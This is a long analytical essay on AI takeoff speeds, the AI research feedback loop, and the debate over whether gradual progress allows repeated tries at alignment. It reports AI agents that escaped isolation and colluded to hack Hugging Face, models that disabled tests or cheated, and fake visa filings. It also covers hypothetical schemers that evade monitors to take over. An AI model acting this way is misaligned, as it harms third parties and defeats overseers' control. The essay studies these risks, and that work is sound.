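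Kokotajlo reasoned that if history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead at the historical pace. No state ever had a 30-year lead over its contemporaries, but leads of four months to three years are fairly common among technology projects. He estimated a 30% or greater chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over the world, even in the kind of future Christiano described. He mainly worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project would use that ability.

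In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project can use all public ideas plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has the most to work with, even if everyone else together discovers far more. This was his answer to the usual objection that a project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined to turn a lead in time into a lead in power. He also expected a project's private ideas to stay private for long enough. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they would not speed up 10 to 100 times, and investors already let AI companies lose money for years.

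Part of his illustration overstates the value of a shorter lead. He equates a lead that has narrowed to six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for a six-month lead to be worth the 30 years he thought sufficient.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published by January 2021, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. This corresponds to every project keeping all its ideas to itself, the case in the formula where *L* stays fixed while *T* falls. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public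 research, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only a little, and the gap in seconds collapses.

Suppose a leader has 90 more ideas than its rival, which gains 30 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. Later the whole field speeds up tenfold, and the leader is 120 ideas ahead. The rival now gains 300 ideas a year, so it needs less than five months to gain 120. The lead has grown by a third in ideas but shrunk by almost seven-eighths in time. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

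Kokotajlo said that his original argument was wrong and thought the corrected version led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely a takeoff spreads among projects, the less likely it is that any of them gains a decisive advantage. One commenter suggested that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, which still grows, rather than on the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that a better model might work that way. This is a gap in the argument, since he had only conjectured that the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion to the pace of progress.

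He still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He believed a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era, and that a takeoff could be lopsided. If a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. He pictured the company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than war, usually after its own AI systems had gained control of the company. Christiano found it plausible that a major world power, but not a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

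Rivals might also pool their research to catch the leader. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be difficult, because a leader can learn a lot from a large, leaky alliance while keeping its own secrets. Christiano thought a coalition would need no special organisation, because it would look much like the ordinary world economy, whose members trade and outgrow anyone who refuses to trade with them. His picture fits the present industry quite well, but it depends on the leader still needing what the rest of the economy produces.

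### How AI research could speed itself up

Kokotajlo's correction depends on most of the leader's progress coming from outside the company. If AI systems did most of the research inside each company, the leader could generate its own progress faster than competitors with weaker systems. This is the main way that a period of small gains and close competition could end.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loop. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model does more of the research that produces better algorithms. But ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against the loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, are among those who have estimated from historical data that earlier discoveries do not help enough on their own to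 make software progress accelerate. For it to accelerate, AI systems doing research would have to make up the difference.

The economists call the result self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In simplified form, their condition is

(progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of progress) > 1

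Each term is an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. Each round of the loop produces a larger proportional gain than the one before if the product of the terms is above 1, but the gains shrink toward zero if it is below 1.

Human work that AI cannot yet do is one of several things that could weaken the loop once it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

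Another constraint is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand extra AI researchers are of limited use if they have to share the same chips. A shortage of good data could have a similar effect, and so could local opposition to data centres, which stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

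Uneven progress could also produce a spurt followed by a stall. If training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, even a hundredfold reduction in that step's compute cuts the total by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI is better at problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making existing code run faster, than at ones that need a long and expensive test. Progress might also speed up in programming and mathematics while messier kinds of work advance at the old pace.

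These bottlenecks are possible, but nobody has shown that any of them will hold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that the evidence for each was not overwhelming and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes the first term 1. The third term is 6.5, the number of points gained on the Epoch index when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if the middle term is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

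They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any speed-up from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become roughly nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

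This is good evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising. One estimate the economists list has it rising tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that figure in the first term, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop has already passed. The threefold estimate does fit the index better. Combined with training compute growing four- or fivefold a year, it implies that the index rises about 17 points a year, while the tenfold estimate implies about 25. Epoch observed a rise of 14 or 15.

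The fourfold gain is also very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a METR survey they cite, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic's August risk report called the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe it had doubled in speed. If the true gain is twofold, each index point is worth about 4%, below both thresholds.

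A loop can speed up progress a lot without being self-sustaining. At 9% a point, the product of the three terms is a little under 0.6, so each gain leads to a further gain nearly 60% as large. These gains add up, and in the long run progress would be more than twice as fast as the same growth in staff and experiments could achieve alone, without an explosion. In the formula for the lead, *T* would roughly halve.

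The middle term is also likely to change. Anthropic's figures from September 2026 suggest that its researchers' way of working changed a great deal within half a year. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company graded the work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

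OpenAI has similar evidence. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from a company report in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

Most of these figures describe how much the companies use AI, and heavy use is compatible with a modest effect on progress. Claude may be leading tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, or that were not delaying progress. In METR's tests on the small-model contest, six AI models started from an already heavily optimised program with a budget of up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human contributors would have produced a speed-up of about four percentage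 points for that money. The test was hard because people had already made the easy improvements, but the same is probably true of a leading laboratory's own code.

The evidence for the loop is stronger on research judgement, which many people expected to remain a human speciality. Cunningham and colleagues describe tests at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20% of published results on a standard test in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. Reproducing results is easier than making new discoveries, but it is a large part of junior researchers' work.

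Forecasts of what happens after full automation differ mostly in how soon they expect bottlenecks to slow progress. The best guess of William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make as much progress in one year as it would in three to five years at the current rate. He calls this more muted than some others predict, and puts the chance of a much larger explosion at perhaps 10% to 20%. Davidson's earlier model dealt with partial automation. He guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with those percentages, because people still supervise all of the work that Claude leads.

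### What faster research would do to the lag

The middle of MacAskill's range is four years of progress in one. If the leader automated its research four months before its nearest rival, it would make 16 months' progress at today's rate before the rival reached the same stage. That is about 20 points on the Epoch index, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rival would then speed up too, but it would follow the same path four months later, so it wouldn't close the gap. In a larger explosion, with ten years of progress in one, the same lag would put the leader 50 points ahead, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2.

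The first of these gaps would probably not let a company dominate the world, but it might let one break into almost any network its rivals defend. The second is large enough that present experience gives little idea of what the leader could do. Cunningham and colleagues similarly write, without giving numbers, that during a rapid acceleration even developers with small differences in technical skill could come to differ greatly in their power over the world.

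Both calculations keep the lag at four months, which assumes that rivals do not catch up by learning from the leader. Automated research could reduce how much they learn. AI systems do not spread ideas by attending conferences or changing employers, as human researchers do, and fewer of the company's staff would understand the newest methods well enough to take them elsewhere. The company would also have a reason to keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, which would leave rivals less to copy.

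Other effects would narrow the gap between rivals. A stolen model could do AI research for the thief as well as serve as a product, so governments would try harder to steal one. If ideas become plentiful but chips remain scarce, a leader with cleverer systems may still have to wait for experiments like everyone else, and companies with similar computing power would stay close. The competitors that fell behind would then mainly be those with too few chips, however good their researchers were.

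## Whether gradual progress gives more than one try at alignment

A company that keeps pace with its rivals still has to keep control of its own systems. Many researchers think small capability gains make this much easier, because developers can make their mistakes on systems too weak to do lasting damage. Others think small gains barely help, because someone will eventually switch on the first system able to take over the world, and nobody will have had practice with a system that capable.

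### The gradualist argument

If each gain is small, each new system closely resembles the last, so the methods that aligned the last one should mostly work on the new one. Where they fail, developers will be able to notice the misbehavior and survive it, because the new system is only slightly more capable than one that could do little harm. They then work out what went wrong and improve their methods before building the next system. They can also use the current system to help, so they have more capable help as the problem gets harder.

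MacAskill thinks of this last step as a chain in which people first have to align a system slightly weaker than AGI. They then have to align AGI with that system's help, and something slightly stronger with the help of both, so they never have to align a strong superintelligence on their own.

Any of these steps could fail. Two systems may be alike in nearly every respect but differ in the one that a safety method depends on. A failure may go undetected, or the first serious one may be too big to survive. Developers might also see a failure and carry on regardless, but that is a problem with companies and governments that would remain even if the technical argument were sound.

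### Garfinkel's criticism of the classic scenario

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how far the older arguments for AI risk depended on a sudden jump in capability. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he described the disaster scenario typically used in these arguments. In it, a single system abruptly becomes far more capable than any other system or person. Its makers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues so effectively that nobody can stop it. In the best-known version, a factory owner asks a superintelligent AI to maximise paperclip production, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips.

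Garfinkel doubted that such jumps were plausible, and he also thought the story had the order of events wrong. In machine learning, developers usually shape a system's behaviour through feedback while it is becoming capable, rather than giving it a goal once it is already highly intelligent. If he is right, they have many chances to notice a system learning the wrong thing before it is good at anything dangerous.

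Two years later, *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguished two claims that people tended to conflate: that AGI will emerge suddenly, and that explosive progress will follow once it exists. Garfinkel was more interested in the first, which he thought writers had mostly taken for granted. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he called it the "brain in the box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, there are only narrow AI systems with modest effects on the world for years. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, there is one system with roughly the abilities of a human mind.

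As an alternative, he sketched a smooth expansion in which AI systems can do more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already does most of those things better than people, and many other highly capable systems exist. This description has fit the uneven progress since then well.

Garfinkel expected that if AI capabilities expanded smoothly, people would see mild versions of each safety problem before severe ones. They could try out techniques on crude systems and adjust them as the systems improved, and some of the intermediate systems would be useful tools for keeping later ones safe. In that case, he would be surprised if safety techniques did not carry over to later systems at all. He admitted that foresight is not enough by itself, since governments have known about climate change for decades without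 dealing with it properly.

Garfinkel's interviewer, Howie Lempel, raised the objection that a truly superintelligent AI would realise it should give no warning, so its developers would see no lies until lying served its purpose. Garfinkel answered that if training methods incline systems to deceive, developers should see clumsy deception well before they face skilled deception. He mentioned a simulated robot gripper that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

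This is a good answer for the early stages, but the gripper had only found a position that earned a reward, without any awareness of being watched. A system that hides its aims because it understands that people would retrain it is more sophisticated. Its developers would probably see a few clumsy attempts at deception and then none, which is also what they would see if training had fixed the problem.

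Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, while calling this a somewhat made-up number. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that progress would eventually become radically faster, but less than a one-in-twenty chance that the change would take two years or less. He also said that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, something discontinuous must have happened. That inference now looks doubtful, because progress has been fast enough for people to take dates around 2030 seriously, yet the Epoch index has shown no very large jump so far. Garfinkel still wanted the field of AI safety to keep growing. He objected mainly that people had written down and tested so little of the argument for it.

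### The dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, every person on Earth will die. Kraus (2025) summarises their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can tell what goals a system will have. Training a system to succeed also trains it to have goals, and those goals are unlikely to require keeping people alive.

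Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try at alignment. They compare it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. A flaw in a space probe often shows up only after launch, when no engineer can reach it.

Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, thought this argument needed a sharp break in AI progress and that the authors had hardly tried to show there would be one. She wrote that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one try. Work on today's systems is useless only if they are too unlike the dangerous one to teach anything about it. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, whereas real systems have spent years in between. Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

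MacAskill similarly complained that the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when developers could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of AI. Yudkowsky had argued elsewhere that a gradual ramp-up is worth little because people must still prevent takeover on the first try or die. MacAskill called this argument misguided.

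#### One try at a different problem

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He asks readers to imagine an asteroid found so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People have flown spacecraft for decades, and what they learned is relevant to the mission. How closely the mission resembles earlier ones affects its chance of success, but people still get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone.

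Harms agrees that slower progress helps and that studying weak systems is worthwhile. He says that a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt may teach people something useful, but they still will not have dealt with an AI strong enough to succeed. He adds that an AI with no hope of taking over has no reason to think much about it. The first dangerous system might therefore also be the first to put serious effort into scheming, although Harms thinks this is hard to predict.

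Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Harms, made the same point in a reply to MacAskill, using a story about a general. A ruler says that his general can never stage a coup, because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it is big enough for a coup to succeed. Every earlier test of the general's loyalty took place when a coup would have failed.

Bensinger then supposes that the ruler can read the general's mind. Early on, the ruler catches the general wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, and tinkers with his mind until he stops. The general now does not think about coups while they are hopeless. Until the general has an army that could win, though, the ruler cannot find out whether the change will last. An AI is a harder case because by the time it can win, its mind will have changed as well as its situation.

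The story shows why the daily number of soldiers doesn't matter, but it doesn't show as clearly that the ruler is doomed. Nearly every country has an army that could overthrow its government, but in most years most armies don't, partly because officers who were loyal before they could rebel stayed loyal afterwards. Early tests of loyalty can therefore be useful. Bensinger claims only that they are not reliable, which seems right.

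#### How sharp the line is

Kraus questioned whether there would be a clear line between the AI systems people can safely study and the first one powerful enough to kill everyone. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes the safely testable systems as "operating under a different regime", and compares relying on them to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were assuming a sudden leap in ability past some threshold, like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

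In the discussion of Harms's post, Collier gave a better reason to doubt the line. She argued that no particular level of intelligence lets an AI take over the world, because success also depends on what everyone else can do to stop it. Designing a new biological weapon, for example, may take many slow experiments however clever the designer is. She expected that a wide range of systems would outperform human experts but still be unable to overthrow humanity single-handedly.

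If she is right, a misaligned AI's chance of winning might rise over several generations from 5% to 20%, then 50%, then 90%. An AI that tried at 5% would probably fail, and people would learn a great deal from the attempt. A more patient AI would wait for better odds, but it would risk being replaced by a successor that wants something else. A gradual rise therefore gives people some chance of a warning they can survive, but only if at least one AI tries early.

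Another commenter rejected the idea of a decisive system and compared AI to genetically engineered humans, whose successive generations might gradually take over companies and governments without any single superhuman seizing power. The reply was that the one-try argument still applies unless people can recover from failure at every stage. A slow loss of control can also become irreversible, and it may be harder to notice than a coup.

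The book's takeover story led to a separate dispute about what counts as sudden. In the story, a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to escape the company's control, and its thoughts drift into a form that the company's tools can't monitor. Collier saw this as an AI suddenly gaining a new ability and a new desire. Bensinger replied that OpenAI's o3 had inspired the sixteen-hour run and that the field regularly makes advances of that size. He also called the story a soft takeoff, because Sable's abilities stall around human level.

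Both descriptions are reasonable, for the same reason that the Epoch index can climb steadily while scores on single tests jump. For alignment, it matters more whether a step breaks the methods in use, and even a very small step can. One commenter imagined a humourless overseer checking the reasoning of an AI that always means what it writes. If the AI learns sarcasm, which nobody would call a discontinuity, the overseer may read every word and still miss the meaning.

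#### What "insufficient" can establish

Harms and Bensinger both denied that MIRI considers present alignment research irrelevant, but they consider it insufficient. Bensinger compared the field to alchemy, where people would have had a better chance of turning lead into gold in ten years than in one, but still not a good chance. He also compared gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

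MacAskill answered that alignment work can fall short to different degrees. He argued that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, people will have done far more of this work, with help from systems close to AGI. They may also have gained time by restricting what untrusted AI systems can do, or by making deals with them. He asked how anyone could be confident enough that all this would fall short to conclude that only a worldwide halt would make a real difference. He put the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and recommended doing many things that each help a little. One reader asked why anyone should be confident that the same work would be enough.

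That reader has a good argument for caution, but the book claims much more. Bensinger's own arithmetic shows the difference. He listed five assumptions he thought MacAskill's hopeful view required, said it was hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together, and concluded that the chance of ruin was in double digits. MacAskill, who rejected several of the assumptions as misreadings of his view, replied that a 10% chance of ruin was not what the book argued for.

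Collier said she would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high. Harms conceded that the book does not show that death is certain. He would be somewhat skeptical of a reader who did not share Yudkowsky's confidence before reading it but did afterward. Bensinger still thought that people would probably die even in a soft takeoff, mainly because alignment is very hard and the companies are careless. Neither reason depends on there being only one try.

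### Splitting one gain into four

Suppose that one large capability gain carries a 40% chance that the developers' alignment methods will fail, with disastrous results, and that the developers could instead make the same gain in four equal steps. How much the smaller steps would help depends on how the chance of failure varies with the size of the step, which each side has to make an assumption about.

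If the chance grows with the square of the gain, a step a quarter of the size is only a sixteenth as likely to fail, so each step has a 2.5% chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure in four steps is then

1 − (1 − 0.025)^4 ≈ 10%

If a large capability gain with a 40% chance of failure is split into four equal steps, the total risk depends on what causes failure. If the chance of failure is proportional to the size of the gain, each step has a 10% chance, and the total is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If failure depends only on crossing the threshold at which a system could take over, the step that crosses it carries the full 40% risk, and splitting the gain leaves the total at 40%.

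These totals count every failure as fatal, but gradualists expect people to survive the early ones. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the fourth step crosses the line and is the only one where failure can be fatal. It also assumes that developers recover from any earlier failure but learn nothing that makes the fourth step safer.

| What the chance of failure depends on | One large gain | Four steps, any failure fatal | Four steps, only the last can be fatal |
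|---|---|---|---|
| The square of the gain | 40% | 10% | 2.5% |
| The gain, in proportion | 40% | 34% | 10% |
| Crossing the line only | 40% | 40% | 40% |

With twenty steps instead of four, the total falls to 2% under the square rule but only to 33% under the proportional rule. Under the proportional rule, small steps alone barely help, and nearly all of the benefit comes from surviving the early failures. So a gradualist needs either the square rule or good reason to think early failures will be visible and survivable. If developers also learn from those failures, the numbers in the last column shrink further.

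Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the bottom row, with the 40% replaced by something close to 100%. The row alone shows only that going slowly does not help, which would be equally true if the chance of failure at the line were 3%. MacAskill's objection about insufficiency therefore holds even if one fully accepts the story of the general.

Small steps can also add risk because they require more new models, and each one might have some chance of going wrong simply because it is new, for example through a botched training run. If that adds 2 percentage points to the risk of every step under the square rule, and any failure is fatal, the total risk is 17% over four steps and 35% over twenty. This is relevant to AI because companies replace their leading models every few months.

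The three rules probably describe different kinds of failure. Ordinary faults, such as a model flattering its users or misreading instructions, should follow one of the first two, because they don't change when a takeover becomes possible. Deliberate deception by a system that is waiting until it can take over would follow the third. If so, gradual progress protects well against ordinary faults but poorly against this kind of deception.

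### Evidence on whether methods carry over

The record up to 2025 is mixed. Collier pointed out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had sent a journalist jealous, angry messages in 2023, but that two years later such open hostility was extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users. She accepted that the techniques that reduced it might not work on much more capable systems. Harms answered that other faults had appeared, such as chatbots that reinforced users' delusions and coding models that quietly disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

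According to a commenter on his post, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 all cheated egregiously in some cases. The companies knew about the problem before release but could not fix it in time. The cheating has since become less common. So the fix for hostility carried over from one generation of models to the next, but it did not prevent a new fault.

Developers can also reduce a fault without knowing its cause, which makes it hard to predict when the remedy will stop working. A MIRI employee gave the example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is usually attributed to training in which people reward flattery, but in a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, models were already quite sycophantic before such training began, and training them harder for approval increased only some forms of sycophancy.

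*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the most direct test of carry-over. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known faults in a target model, including deception, sycophancy and a willingness to obey users who try to talk it out of its safety rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested the results on public safety benchmarks and tried again, while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

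They found fixes for all ten faults. The best fixes also worked on safety tests that the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. If effective compute rises in step with model size, a 4.7-fold increase is worth about ten points on the Epoch index, based on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. That is eight months' progress and more than four times the median gain between one record holder and the next. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that these methods can keep working after a capability gain well above the usual size.

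For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the people closed 20%. But the agents could test and revise their ideas, while each person had to submit a method without trying it first. Some of the difference may therefore come from repeated tries with feedback rather than the agents' ability, though the experiment can't separate the two. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect people with one try to mostly fail, as they did here, and gradualists would expect repeated attempts with feedback to do far better.

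The title of the study's paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the claim to well-characterized failures. People had already noticed, described and built a test for each of the ten faults, and the agents could not have looked for a fault that nobody had thought to measure. Successors can also differ from earlier models in ways other than size, such as how they are trained and used. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a shared goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

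MacAskill's chain also requires a weaker system to help align a stronger one, and there is some evidence on whether it can. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asks whether models that help build their successors can also help align them. Anthropic had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. In such experiments, people can usually check the strong model's answers afterwards, which would be harder if the model understood the subject better than any human.

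All of these results come from systems that could not have taken over the world. They make the top two rows of the table more believable for ordinary faults, but they are very little evidence about the bottom row. Someone who believes the story of the general would have predicted the same results. No safe experiment can fully settle the matter, but researchers could learn something by training a model to wait for an opportunity and then checking whether their methods detect this behavior.

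A further difficulty arises well below that line. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a chain in which each AI agent helps people align the next. An agent might sabotage the research, or the agents and people might fail to find a solution and know that they had failed. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, in which there is no sabotage but the research contains serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. This is a real danger because much of alignment research, unlike improving a benchmark score, involves vague questions, such as whether a set of tests covers the behaviour that matters, and people find it hard to tell a good answer from a persuasive one.

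Hidden errors of this kind undo much of the benefit of small steps. Under the proportional rule, four steps carry a risk of only 10% if developers notice and repair every failure in the first three. If they notice none, and each flaw passes into the next model, the risk goes back up to 34%. The developers would also begin the fourth step believing that their methods had worked three times.

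## Whether early failures lead developers and governments to act

Small capability gains might also make AI safer by changing who works on the problem. If weak systems misbehave publicly, companies and governments will have their own reasons to respond, and they may do much of the safety work before any system could take over. In 2022 this was only a prediction. By December 2026, several AI companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so there is now some evidence about how companies and governments respond to such failures.

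### Shlegeris's argument and the case for hidden problems

In a 2022 post about takeoff speeds, Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research argued that in a fast takeoff, the risk of AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it already was, so the people who worry about it have to do most of the alignment research themselves. In a slow takeoff, many parts of the alignment problem appear early, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and industry puts a lot of effort into solving them. He thought the people who worried first should then work out which parts industry will neglect. He described this as an odd collaboration across time with a much larger group of future researchers, who will be in charge of the powerful systems but may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead.

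He had changed his mind about several well-known alignment proposals because he now thought companies would adopt simple versions of them anyway. For example, a company that trains a system to answer questions will naturally use its existing systems to help judge the answers. He was less sure that companies would push such methods as far as they could go.

A commenter agreed that problems would appear early but denied that this would make the risk of takeover more obvious. Companies train away the faults that customers can see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, so training rewards answers that look good, whether or not they are good. The systems that look most successful at any time would therefore be those whose training had favoured hidden problems over visible ones.

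Shlegeris replied that people who use a system a lot notice when it is slightly misaligned. He thought most machine-learning researchers would agree that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way people disliked, and that they knew this partly from using it. He expected small AI catastrophes to make the danger more obvious too. He also pointed out that many people had become more worried about AI takeover over the previous five years just from seeing what AI could do, although they would never have said such systems were impossible.

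The commenter thought the Facebook example supported the opposite conclusion. Users disliked the click-chasing, so Facebook changed what it measured. Echo chambers lasted longer because people like their own feeds, but they could still see the effect on others and complain. The faults most likely to persist are those that nobody notices, or that nobody traces back to the feed.

Both could be partly right. A series of visible failures can alarm the public even if companies patch each one within a month. But the alarm does little good if the patches remove only the failures people can see, so how companies and governments responded to the 2026 incidents matters more than how many there were.

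### What developers noticed, and when

The best-documented incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

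OpenAI had two earlier chances to step in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI realising. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this on 21 July.

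The failures in May and June count against the idea that early failures prompt action. They were mild and informative, and the people best placed to respond saw them but carried on. OpenAI conceded in its report that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have ...". Such signals are easier to recognize in hindsight, since a company running tens of thousands of agents presumably gets many alerts that lead nowhere. But developers will have the same excuse next time, when they will probably have more alerts to sort through.

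OpenAI's public disclosure had a stronger effect than the private warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, and Anadolu Agency reported that the cases went back to April.

More cases emerged in October. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department did not process any of them. In another incident, a model falsely reported a murder to the police in Philadelphia. RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* says that Anthropic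 detected these incidents in late September, about four months after the first application.

Gradualists expect survivable failures like these. But several went unnoticed for weeks or months, and nobody could learn from them during that time.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the failures became public. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security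 overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

No law required any of this, and the companies acted within weeks, at some disadvantage to themselves and while close competitors kept working. This supports Shlegeris's view. But the pauses were short. OpenAI's two training pauses totalled 25 days, which would have lost it only about one point on the Epoch index even if all its progress had stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the report that its predecessor would not be released, and the best model that month was ahead of the long-term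 trend.

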